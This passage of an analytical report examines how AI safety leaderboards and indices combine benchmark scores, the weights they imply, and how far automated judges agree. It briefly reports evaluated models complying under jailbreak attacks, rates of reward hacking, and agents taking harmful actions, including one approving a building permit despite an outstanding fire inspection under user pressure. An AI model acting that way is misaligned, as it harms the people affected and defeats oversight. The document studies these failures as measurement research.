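| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Grok-4 has an overall score of 0.84 but only 0.40 on HarmBench, and DeepSeek R1 has 0.87 overall but 0.47 on HarmBench. A reader who saw only the means would probably think both models were fairly safe.

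Yet ranking the models by their minimum score instead of their mean would only swap Gemini and Llama, which are 0.01 apart on HarmBench. Scores on the other four benchmarks all lie between 0.92 and 1.00, so those benchmarks barely separate the models. HarmBench accounts for 0.116 of the 0.144 points between GPT-5 and Grok-4, or about four fifths. It determines nearly all of the order with a weight of only one fifth, so a benchmark's stated weight can be very different from its influence on the ranking.

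HarmBench has this influence only while it still separates the models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* and *HarmBench* pages, which use a later release of HELM Safety with 81 models, mark both benchmarks as saturated. Once the leading models all score near the top on every component, tiny differences decide their order.

The choice of test within a component also affects the score. HELM Safety gives models HarmBench's harmful requests directly, whereas the original HarmBench combined them with 16 kinds of attack. Kaiyom and colleagues also tested nine models with one automated attack, which adds apparent gibberish to the request. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.913 to 0.625 and GPT-4 Turbo from 0.898 to 0.602, but GPT-4o mini fell only from 0.849 to 0.765, moving from the lowest score of the three to the highest. Including the attacked version in the average would have changed these models' scores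 even if the formula and weights stayed the same.

A letter grade can make it harder to notice that a high score has offset low ones. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an index based partly on requirements of the EU's AI Act. GPT-5.4 scores 75 overall on this index, which earns a B, or "Good." The three scores printed beside the total are 60, 100 and 64, and their plain mean rounds to 75. The 60 and 64 would each fall in the range for a C, but the perfect score on the other dimension raises the overall grade to a B.

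### An average of experts' grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also uses averages, but of grades assigned by reviewers. The institute let reviewers use "discretionary weights" when they graded each domain, so each reviewer could decide how much each piece of evidence mattered. It then converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

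HELM Safety is one of nine indicators in the domain for current harms, which is one of six domains. If a reviewer treated all nine indicators equally, HELM Safety would make up about 1.9% of a company's overall score, and HarmBench, which is a fifth of HELM Safety, would make up about 0.4%. HarmBench's weight follows from the number of headings at each level, whether or not anyone at the institute decided that it should count for so little.

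Similarly, splitting one topic into two domains gives it more weight. The institute has separate domains for risk assessment and safety frameworks. Merging them would leave five domains, each worth a fifth of the total, and risk assessment's share would fall from a sixth to about a tenth.

High grades in some domains can substantially offset low grades in others. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, the domain about plans for controlling extremely powerful AI. A critic who thinks existential safety matters most could object that publishing documents shouldn't make up for having no adequate plan. But replacing the average with the lowest domain grade would make the index much less informative. Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Meta and Mistral would both be among those six, although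 their overall scores were 1.32 and 0.33.

### Counting failures over all prompts

MLCommons has graded AI systems from the beginning. Its trial version, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), had 43,090 prompts and a grading system that people could adjust for different uses. It named 13 hazard categories but had tests for only seven. Leaving a hazard untested has the same effect on a total as giving it a weight of zero. Vidgen and colleagues warned people not to use this version to assess real systems, and they removed the names of all the models they had tested.

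AILuminate compares the number of violating responses a system gives with the number a reference system gives. A system is rated "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many as the reference. When testers count violations over all prompts, each hazard is weighted by its share of the prompts, so doubling the number of fraud prompts would double fraud's weight relative to the other hazards.

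Counting this way also lets good results on some hazards offset bad results on another. Suppose a benchmark has ten hazards with 1,000 prompts each, and the reference system fails on 1% of the prompts for every hazard, or 100 prompts in total. Another system fails on 140 weapons prompts and no others. It has 1.4 times as many violations as the reference, so it would earn "Good," although it is 14 times as likely to fail on a weapons prompt. If the grade were based on the worst hazard instead, the system would fall far outside the band for "Good."

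Under either approach, systems with similar results can get different grades if they fall on opposite sides of a border. MLCommons warns of substantial uncertainty in its results from the choice of prompts, mistakes by the automated judge, and variation in models' answers to the same prompt. Two systems with 1.45 and 1.55 times the reference's violations would get different grades, though a second round of testing might easily reverse those grades.

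### Rules that penalize uneven results

Some leaderboards have moved away from the arithmetic mean. In *Libra-Leaderboard*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) ranked 26 language models on safety and capability combined. They objected that averaging the two rewards a developer as much for improving only one as for improving both.

They also considered the root mean square, which squares the scores, averages the squares and takes the square root. This makes the problem worse, because squaring the scores themselves gives extra credit for high ones. Li and colleagues chose the distance to the optimum. With safety x and capability y, both from 0 to 1, the overall score is

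1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2).

If one model scores 0.60 for safety and 0.90 for capability, and another scores 0.75 for both, each has an average of 0.75. The uneven model scores higher than the other under the root mean square (0.76 to 0.75) but lower under the distance rule (0.71 to 0.75).

Libra-Leaderboard uses the rule in the last row of the table for A, B and C, but to combine safety with capability rather than different harms with each other. Its overall ranking therefore doesn't show which model is safest. A model that scores 0.70 for safety and 0.90 for capability gets 0.78 overall, while a model that scores 0.80 for safety and 0.70 for capability gets 0.75. The less safe model ranks higher because it is much more capable. That may suit a buyer who wants a good all-round model, but a buyer looking for the safest one should sort by the safety score, which the leaderboard allows.

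HiveTrace ranks guardrails, or safety filters, using the harmonic mean, another rule that penalizes weak results. A guardrail can fail by blocking safe content or by letting harmful content through, and the harmonic mean of the two success rates is twice their product divided by their sum. A guardrail that passes 95% of safe content but catches only 50% of harmful content has an arithmetic mean of 72.5% and a harmonic mean of about 65.5%. HiveTrace then takes the harmonic mean again across related datasets, such as several collections of jailbreaks, so that good results on easy datasets don't outweigh a poor result on a hard one.

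A harmonic mean would rank B first with 84.0, C second with 83.5 and A third with 81.4. It penalizes A more than the geometric mean does and less than the minimum does. There is no mathematical reason to call one of these penalties correct, so a leaderboard's makers have to decide how bad an uneven model is before they can choose a formula.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a ranking built around the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The firm's Safety Index combines five evaluations (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four adapt public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The original FORTRESS, from Scale Labs, tests safeguards against misuse that threatens national security and public safety. Artificial Analysis developed the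 fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse harmful requests when users apply common jailbreaking techniques.

The index leaves out many harms on purpose. Artificial Analysis and its partners, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, listed risks in five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias. The first version of the index tests for offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It doesn't test for disclosure of personal information, deception, sycophancy or bias, and it postpones testing for non-consensual sexual imagery. Artificial Analysis wanted to begin with harms that almost everyone condemns. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgment, and privacy because it depends so much on context.

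This is a reasonable way to build an index that people with different politics can accept. It also avoids some of the hardest questions about weights, since nobody has to decide how many points of political bias equal a point of help with explosives. But leaving these harms out gives them a weight of zero in the total. A model that refuses every weapons request but flatters users into terrible decisions could get an excellent score, and a buyer who knew only the name "Safety Index" would have no reason to suspect the flattery.

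Other testers measure some of what the index leaves out. On the same day, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company that supported the list of risks, launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. The 12 it developed with NVIDIA cover all five areas, including bias and human-AI interaction. Another measures reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of completing it. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. To add such results to a single index, someone would have to decide whether a 9% rate of reward hacking is better or worse than a 9% rate of answering requests about explosives.

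#### Open and proprietary models

Artificial Analysis tests open-weight and proprietary models differently. It tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, with any filters the developer runs there. It runs open-weight models on local machines without separate safety filters. It aims to imitate what a determined wrongdoer could do, and someone who downloads a model can leave the filters off.

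Suppose two models each refuse 85% of harmful requests by themselves, and a filter would raise either one to 97%. If one is proprietary and the other is open-weight, the index would record 97% for the proprietary model, which is tested with its filter, and 85% for the open-weight model, which is tested without one. That difference matters to anyone worried about misuse by people who run models themselves. But it would mislead a bank that plans to install the open-weight model with a filter and offer it only through its own app, because the bank's customers would never use the unfiltered version that Artificial Analysis tested.

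#### The weight on refusal

Artificial Analysis combines models' refusal rate on harmful requests with their compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, to avoid rewarding blanket refusal. It uses a weighted mean that favors refusal because the harms are serious.

The weight an overall score gives to refusing harmful requests can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model X refuses 98% of harmful requests and complies with 70% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 90% and complies with 95%. If refusal has weight w, X scores 98w + 70(1 − w) and Y scores 90w + 95(1 − w). X ranks higher only when w is above 25/33, or about 0.76.

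| Weight on refusal | X (98% refusal, 70% compliance) | Y (90% refusal, 95% compliance) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 84.0 | 92.5 | Y |
| 0.67 | 88.8 | 91.7 | Y |
| 0.75 | 91.0 | 91.3 | Y |
| 0.80 | 92.4 | 91.0 | X |
| 0.90 | 95.2 | 90.5 | X |

Any weight above 0.50 favors refusal, so an index that favors refusal could rank either X or Y first. X refuses 30 of every 100 harmless requests, which would make it very annoying for a nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about malware. Y answers 10 of every 100 harmful requests, five times as many as X. The right weight depends partly on how many users make each kind of request and how much damage the harmful answers would do.

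A weighted arithmetic mean can give a high score to a program that refuses every request. If refusing harmful requests has a weight of 0.80 and answering harmless ones has a weight of 0.20, that program gets 80 points. A model that refused 75% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would get 79 and rank below it, even though the program is useless. A harmonic or geometric mean would give the program zero. People who run a ranking and want a heavy weight on refusal have good reason to use one of those means or require a minimum level of compliance with harmless requests.

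#### When the components change

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which ranks capability, not safety, but shows how much the choice of tests can affect a ranking. In September 2026 the firm released three versions within about a week. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Claude Fable 5.1 began with 66 points and GPT-6 Astra with 61. Four days later, a version that added new tests and dropped a science test that had become too easy put them at 57 and 55. Three days after that, another version added tests of work in a computer terminal and of office automation, and the two models tied at 53. Astra closed the five-point gap because the new tests included kinds of work at which it was stronger. The changes were sensible, since the firm was raising the share of private tests from 20% to 45% to stop models from scoring well by memorizing answers. Version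 5 followed in October, and IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model had grown from 3 points to 12. Adding new harms to a safety index, as Artificial Analysis plans to do, could likewise shift models' relative scores without any model becoming safer or more dangerous.

The latest version of that capability index also has a rule that safety rankings could borrow. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an office automation test in which a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail, however well it does the rest. The index then averages the results over all tasks, so the model can still make up the lost credit on the others. A designer can therefore prevent good work from offsetting a violation at one level of the scoring and allow it at another.

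### What developers gain from each rule

Once developers care about their rank, the scoring formula also influences what they work on. Vidgen and colleagues list creating incentives to improve safety among the long-term goals of their work. But a developer who wants a higher total gains most by working wherever a week of effort adds the most points, which may not be on the model's most dangerous weakness.

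Suppose the developer of model C can raise either its self-harm score from 90 to 95 or its weapons score from 70 to 75. The rule for combining scores determines how much each improvement would raise the overall score.

| Rule | Points gained on self-harm improvement | Points gained on weapons improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Geometric mean | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Closeness to the ideal point | 0.7 | 2.7 |
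| Minimum | 0 | 5.0 |

Suppose the improvement on self-harm takes two weeks and the one on weapons takes ten. Under the arithmetic mean, the developer gains more points per week by working on self-harm. The same is true under the geometric mean, which gives slightly more points for weapons, but not enough to make up for work that takes five times as long. Closeness to the ideal point gives almost four times as many points for weapons, which still isn't quite enough. The minimum is the only method that gives her more for working on weapons, but it would give her nothing for a quick improvement on self-harm that might protect many users.

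Raising the weight on weapons can also change her choice. Under a weighted mean, equal improvements add points in proportion to their weights, so weapons would need more than five times the weight of self-harm to justify five times the work. An expert who weights each harm by how much it matters could therefore still steer developers toward the wrong work, because some harms take more work to reduce than others.

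An average can give developers a reason to fix a model's worst result rather than make easy, unimportant improvements. In the HELM Safety scores from November 2025, Grok-4 could raise its mean score by at most 0.012 by perfecting its answers on BBQ, but by up to 0.12 by perfecting HarmBench, its worst result. It had almost no easy gains left on the other tests. The mean therefore gave its developer a strong reason to work on HarmBench, provided that this didn't take more than ten times as much effort as perfecting BBQ.

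A heavy weight on refusal can also reward developers for blocking harmless requests. Suppose a stricter filter would make a model refuse an additional 2% of harmful requests and an additional 5% of harmless ones. The filter would raise the model's weighted score, and so help it climb the ranking, whenever refusal has a weight above 5/7, or about 0.71. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the filter would block five more harmless requests for every two more harmful ones. Harmless requests are far more common in ordinary use, so the ratio there would be much higher.

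The company index also offers points that take little effort to earn. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company took part in the Future of Life Institute's own survey. Five of the nine companies returned it in 2026, and they took the first five places. This doesn't show that answering the survey caused their high ranking. Companies with more safety work to report may be more willing to answer, and the survey gave reviewers evidence they would otherwise have lacked. Still, fifth-placed Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not respond. If reviewers had treated all indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on this one would have added about 0.07 points.

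Keeping the weights secret would make such calculations harder for companies. The institute partly does this by letting reviewers choose their own weights and keeping individual grades confidential. But outsiders then can't check whether the ranking would change if the evidence within a domain were weighted differently. A company that drops a place can see its grade in each domain, but not how much each piece of evidence counted toward it.

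Other leaderboards publish their rules but hide the questions. Vidgen and colleagues suggest that clear definitions of each hazard, combined with private prompts, would encourage developers to improve safety generally instead of training on the test. Li and colleagues planned to draw a new selection of safety datasets every quarter and publish the retired prompts so that outsiders could inspect them. Hiding and replacing prompts makes memorizing answers less useful, but a developer who knows that fraud and weapons have equal weights can still choose to work on fraud if it is easier to improve, without seeing a prompt.

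## What the overall score hides: results by kind of harm

Two models can both have very uneven safety results and still rank in the same order whichever formula is used for the overall score. Suppose model A responds safely to 95% of fraud prompts and 60% of privacy prompts, while model B does so for 85% and 50%. A is ten points ahead on each harm, so the average correctly ranks it first, although it hides how poorly both models do on privacy. If B scored 75% on privacy, each model would be ahead on one harm, and their order would depend on how the harms were weighted.

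To find out how much an overall ranking loses, its critics would have to show that real models' profiles cross, meaning that one model is safer than another on some kinds of harm and less safe on others. Critics often point only to uneven profiles, which don't by themselves make a ranking misleading.

### Twenty models and ten kinds of harm

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial models in May and June 2025 with a tool made by Aymara AI, the startup where Contreras works. The tool turned each of ten written policies, such as a ban on affirming false information, into 25 prompts, and a language model marked every answer safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 prompts on which a second model found the marking inconsistent, leaving between 20 and 25 for each harm. A human rater judged 226 answers without seeing the model's marks and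 agreed with the model on 93% of them.

Overall scores ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. Scores varied more between kinds of harm than between models.

| Kind of harm | Average of 20 models (%) | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7 | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| Malicious use, such as scams | 91.8 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1 | 68.2 | 100.0 |
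| Illegal activities | 84.6 | 52.0 | 100.0 |
| Self-harm | 79.5 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Copyright | 76.6 | 27.3 | 100.0 |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0 | 43.5 | 95.7 |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0 | 8.7 | 100.0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3 | 9.1 | 45.5 |

Twenty models and ten harms give 200 scores, and we can calculate the sources of variation among them from Contreras's published statistics. About 64% of the variation comes from some harms being harder than others for the models in general. Another 15% comes from differences between the models' overall averages. The remaining 21% is a mixture of chance and real differences in which harms each model handles relatively well or badly.

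With so few prompts per harm, chance could account for perhaps a third of that remainder. On this rough estimate, an overall score captured about half of the difference between models. The rest was in which harms each model handled well, and some of that may be an artifact of the scale, because models can't differ much on a harm where most of them score 100%.

Command R, which ranked last overall, scored 90.9% on misinformation. This was below the average of 95.7% on an easy test, on which twelve models had perfect scores. Contreras nevertheless takes the score to show that weak models can excel in particular areas.

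Grok 3 is a better example of a model whose overall score understates its performance. It came 13th with 68.7%, but scored at least 40.9% on every harm. The models ranked second to sixth all averaged over 83%, yet each fell to 31.8% on at least one harm. If Contreras had ranked the models by their lowest score, Grok 3 would have tied for second place. Even this example rests on little data, since the difference between 40.9% and 31.8% is two prompts out of 22.

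### How large a lead has to be

The top five models in this study scored 86.2%, 86.0%, 85.6%, 85.5% and 85.3%. When a harm has 22 prompts, changing the verdict on one answer moves a model's overall score by about 0.45 points. Two changed verdicts could have put Claude Haiku 3.5 level with GPT-4.1 Nano in fifth place.

Contreras first tested whether the 20 averages differed more than chance would explain, and found that they did, though only just (p = 0.04). Contreras then compared the models in pairs. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and with the usual 5% threshold, nine or ten pairs would look different by luck even if every model were equally safe. Contreras used a test that corrects for this and found no significant difference between any two models, not even between the first and the last, which were 34 points apart.

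This doesn't mean that Claude Haiku 3.5 and Command R were equally safe. Contreras attributes the lack of a detectable difference to the small sample, since each model had only ten scores, one per harm. The choice of test also made differences harder to detect. It treated the large gap between a model's misinformation and privacy scores as random noise, although nearly every model had the same gap. With that much apparent noise, two models had to be about 40 points apart to count as different.

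All the models answered the same prompts, so a tester can compare them harm by harm, which removes the effect of some harms being harder for every model. A rough recalculation from the published averages suggests that a lead of about 21 points would then be enough to distinguish two models. Claude Haiku 3.5 would be distinguishable from about the last six models, but not from the 13 directly below it. Contreras's data are therefore enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom, but not to rank the models in 20 separate places.

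A leaderboard could show the uncertainty in its scores by grouping models into broad bands or printing a margin of error beside each score. Testing with more prompts would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. The choice of harms also affects the ranking, so a tester who picked a different set of ten harms might get a different order, however many prompts she wrote for each.

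These models are now old, so the ranking is no longer a good basis for choosing one. Newer studies are better evidence of whether one model can still be safer than another on some kinds of harm and less safe on others.

### Where newer models change places

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied overall in AIR-BENCH Live, but each did better than the other on some kinds of harm. *SEAM* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a computer through its screens, has a similar case. It reports how often each agent took a harmful action in six families of harm. The table shows the share of trials that ended in a harmful action for seven of the ten agents. Agent names are abbreviated, and a suffix marks a variant of the same agent, as in QMax and QMax-h.

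| Agent | Medical (%) | Allergies (%) | Vulnerable people (%) | Physical environment (%) | Authority and eligibility (%) | Privacy and consent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMax | 95 | 89 | 94 | 95 | 89 | 83 |
| DS-h | 50 | 42 | 60 | 71 | 42 | 40 |
| QMax-h | 43 | 42 | 57 | 55 | 58 | 29 |
| GLM-h | 43 | 39 | 53 | 47 | 42 | 46 |
| Q3.8-t | 37 | 30 | 57 | 51 | 33 | 29 |
| Kimi-m | 27 | 29 | 55 | 46 | 40 | 32 |
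| 1017-h | 20 | 14 | 19 | 20 | 16 | 17 |

QMax-h and GLM-h have nearly the same average, 47% and 45%, where lower is safer. GLM-h was 16 points safer on tasks about authority and eligibility, while QMax-h was 17 points safer on tasks about privacy and consent. A company that handles confidential records would want QMax-h, despite its slightly worse average. Each agent had fewer than 50 trials in each of these two groups of tasks, so either gap could be due to chance. These two agents also show the most striking contrast among many possible pairs, which makes a chance result more likely.

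Weaker evidence comes from other studies, which show large differences between one model's results on different harms. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected over 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models and scored how harmful the content was from 0 to 1, which an attack success rate doesn't measure. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 for content that helps people jailbreak models and 0.35 for content that infringes copyright. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanizing content.

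Ma and colleagues correctly conclude that overall safety scores hide such differences. But GLM-5.1's two scores alone don't show that its rank among models would change from one kind of harm to the other. Every model might write more harmful scams than dehumanizing text by a similar margin, which would leave the ranking the same for both.

The same researchers also found differences within a single category, harassment. DeepSeek's model wrote step-by-step instructions, while Kimi's invented realistic personal details to make its threats more convincing. Two models could get the same score for harassment and still be dangerous in different ways, so a profile with one number per harm also loses information.

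Sometimes the gap between two models is so large that the breakdown by kind of harm hardly matters. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI agents in 1,072 simulated work scenarios, divided equally among 16 kinds of risk. In one scenario, an agent handling building permits receives a summary that wrongly says a building has passed all its inspections. The original records show that a fire inspection is still outstanding. Another language model, playing the user, presses the agent over several messages to approve the permit anyway. In the published example, the agent checked the records, ignored the problem and moved the permit to its final stage.

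On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both below 10%, and Llama-3.3-70B was above 80%. The overall rate would be enough for a buyer choosing between one of those Claude models and Llama. Five other models were close to 50%, so a buyer choosing among them would have more reason to look at the separate risks.

Failure rates varied widely across those risks. Agents failed in 77.9% of runs where the context misled them, as in the permit scenario, and in 71.5% of runs that tested whether they stayed reliable over many steps. They failed much less often when the limit was explicit, such as when someone interrupted them and they had to stop.

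Jia and colleagues also ran every scenario twice, once telling the agent that it was trusted to work independently and once warning it about the limits of its authority. The warning made most agents safer overall, but it helped much less with misleading context and the other risks that test an agent's reliability. A developer who saw only the improved total might think the warning had reduced all the risks about equally.

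Most models also share weaknesses on other recent tests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested how well assistants understand the dangers of a situation they see from the user's point of view. Most of the open models and both closed ones did worst on sexual harm, and psychological harm was often second worst. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, 11 of 15 models got the lowest of their six scores on protection from social harm. An average hides these weaknesses from buyers, but they affect the ranking less because most models share them.

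### Whether one common factor explains the scores

If models that score well on one kind of harm nearly always score well on the others, the scores may reflect a common factor, a single quantity that explains most of the differences between models. School results often work this way. Pupils who are good at mathematics tend to be good at reading too, so averaging the two marks usually loses little information.

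Researchers look for a common factor by calculating correlations between models' scores on different harms. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two harms rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

SEAM's results give the strongest evidence for a common factor. QMax took the most harmful actions in all six families of harm, and 1017-h took the fewest in all six. Across the ten agents, the correlations between families range from 0.87 to 0.99, and a single factor could account for about 94% of the variation in the six sets of scores. Ranking these agents by a weighted average of their six scores would give nearly the same order whatever the weights, apart from a few close pairs.

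Part of this agreement comes from the choice of agents. Four of them appear in two variants, and in every pair the variant with a suffix was safer on all six harms, so whatever distinguishes the variants moves all the scores in the same direction. The agents also range from very safe to very unsafe, and correlations are usually higher in a group that varies this much.

Five of the agents (DS-h, QMax-h, GLM-h, Q3.8-t and Kimi-m) have similar averages, between 38% and 51%. Among these five, the correlation between authority and privacy falls from 0.87 to about −0.1, so an agent's result on one did not predict its result on the other. The correlation between medical harm and allergies, which are closely related, is still about 0.9. Five agents are far too few for a precise estimate. But buyers usually choose among models of similar quality, so a strong factor across a whole leaderboard may not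 help them much.

The five benchmarks in HELM Safety also vary in how closely their scores correlate. Across the six models whose scores the Future of Life Institute recorded in 2025, HarmBench has a correlation of about 0.8 with SimpleSafetyTests but only about 0.1 with XSTest. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests both check whether models comply with harmful requests, while XSTest also penalizes over-refusal. These figures are very rough because they come from only six models, and the XSTest scores were so close together that a strong correlation with any other benchmark was unlikely.

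Researchers have also found reasons to score closely related harms separately. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a method for judging medical answers, scores answers on seven kinds of harm. It compared the scores on each pair and concluded that none was redundant. Two kinds of harm can be highly correlated without being redundant, as long as some answers are bad on one and not on the other.

#### Whether the factor is general ability

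The common factor could be general ability, since a more capable model might be better at recognizing a harmful request. *SG-Bench* (2024) found that larger models were safer within two older families, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 2. If ability explained most of the differences, a safety leaderboard would largely repeat the capability rankings that buyers already have, and developers could raise their rank without working on safety.

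Newer results don't support such a simple relationship. In HearsayBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's own capability measure, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score by more than half a point and led Kimi-K2.6 by more than a point, but it scored barely higher than Kimi on avoiding harm.

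In HarmProfile, more capable models tended to produce content that was more harmful, but the correlation between harmfulness and a model's rating on a popular capability leaderboard was 0.35, which could be due to chance. More capable models also produced a wider variety of harmful content, and that correlation, 0.55, was statistically significant. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the harmfulness score rose from 0.40 for a model with 9 billion parameters to 0.66 for one with 27 billion, then fell to 0.63 for one with 122 billion.

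These findings can all be true because the studies measured different things. A larger model may recognize and refuse more harmful requests but write a more dangerous answer when it does comply. So whether more capable models look safer depends on whether the tester counts failures or measures their severity.

#### What a strong factor would justify

A strong common factor across kinds of harm would be a good reason to trust the order on a leaderboard. The weight given to each harm would hardly affect the order, and a tester could predict much of a model's profile from its results on a few well-chosen harms. But the factor would not necessarily be a single trait called safety. Scores on different harms would also be very highly correlated if the models differed only in how readily they refused requests, and only results on harmless requests could rule this out.

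Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that the jailbreak success rate, the usual measure of how often attacks work, combines several causes of failure in one number. A tester who sees it rise in another language therefore can't tell why. They propose a statistical model that tries to estimate each cause separately.

A common factor also describes differences between models, not how safe any of them is. In SEAM, seven of the ten agents took harmful actions in over half of the trials involving vulnerable people and over half of those involving the physical environment. No ranking would show this. A common factor cannot rule out exceptions either. If 50 models have parallel profiles and the 51st is safe on everything except biological weapons, the correlations will hardly change, even though that exception could matter more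 than all the other results.

### When automated judges disagree

All these results depend on which judge decides whether an answer is harmful, and different judges can give the same model different profiles. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) examined retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults a set of documents before it answers. The study put 346 harmful questions to five small open models, with and without documents from Wikipedia. Three language models built to detect harmful content then judged every answer: Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard.

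Overall, the judges flagged similar shares of the answers as unsafe, but they differed greatly on particular harms.

| Kind of harm | LlamaGuard (%) | ShieldGemma (%) | WildGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Assault | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Hate speech | 15.5 | 16.5 | 25.0 |
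| All 20 kinds of harm | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

A tester who used only ShieldGemma would conclude that these models almost never help with fraud. Its fraud figure is probably low because ShieldGemma checks answers against four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content), and none is specifically about fraud. Its overall figure still falls between the other two because it flagged more answers about weapons and violence.

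Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, and the other two pairs had 0.47 and 0.48. These figures are lower than the shares of matching verdicts because kappa corrects for chance. LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma each called most answers safe, so they would agree about 74% of the time by chance. Their kappa of just under 0.5 means they agreed on about 86% of answers.

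That helps to explain why Jia and colleagues seem to have found much better agreement. Their four judges mostly agreed at a rate above 0.85 on whether an agent had behaved safely. If that figure is the share of matching verdicts, it is close to the share in RAG-Safety-Bench, but somewhat more impressive, because nearly half of the agents' runs were unsafe and so judges would match less often by chance. The researchers also gave their judges specific criteria for each scenario, which probably left less room for different ideas of harm.

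Other comparisons point to real disagreement. Ma and colleagues scored the harmfulness of the HarmProfile outputs with two methods, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.41. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven hate speech detection systems and found that the choice of system strongly affected which content was flagged. Some of this disagreement comes from different views of what counts as harm rather than from judges' mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, draws on seven existing datasets with different notions of unsafe content and, by design, does not merge them into one universal policy.

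A judge's own overall score can also hide its weaknesses. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tests models that screen text, images and other media. OmniGuard-7B had the best overall score of the specialized models, 86.0, because of its results for usefulness and reliability. On safety it scored 67.1, compared with 87.2 for the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni-30B.

These disagreements are a bigger problem for profiles than for totals. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser averaged over many answers, all three judges showed broadly the same trends, because a judge that was lenient on one harm was often strict on another. This is a fair argument for overall scores, but the errors cancel only if the benchmark has a suitable mix of harms. On fraud and financial crimes alone, ShieldGemma's average would be 0.5% and WildGuard's 19.6%. Of the 987 questions in the full RAG-Safety-Bench, 304 are about explosives, so the researchers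 used a smaller, more balanced set for their comparison.

A profile gives each harm its own score, so a strict judge on weapons can't offset a lenient one on fraud. But a reader who sees 0.2% for fraud and 33% for chemical weapons could easily mistake a difference in how strictly the two harms were judged for a difference in the models. Comparing two models on the same harm is safer because the same judge marked both. Even then, if the judge flags almost nothing, the scores can't show which model is more likely to help with fraud.

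Using several judges helps only partly. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of their three judges flagged it. Since ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud, the other two nearly always both had to flag an answer for it to count, and the combined rate for fraud was 13.0%, lower than either of them gave separately. No-Harm-Jury takes the median score of five models, which protects the result from one or two unreliable judges, but not when most of them miss the same kind of harm. Before relying on a low rate for a particular harm, a tester would need to have people check a sample of the relevant answers, including some that every judge called safe.

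## Harms that differ in severity and frequency

Even if every verdict on a model's answers is correct, a failure rate measures only how often the answers were harmful. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts asking for insults and 100 asking for help with weapons, and the overall score is the plain average of the two failure rates. One more usable weapon instruction makes a model's score half a percentage point worse, the same as one more insult, even though the instruction might get people killed and the insult might only upset someone.

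### Expected harm

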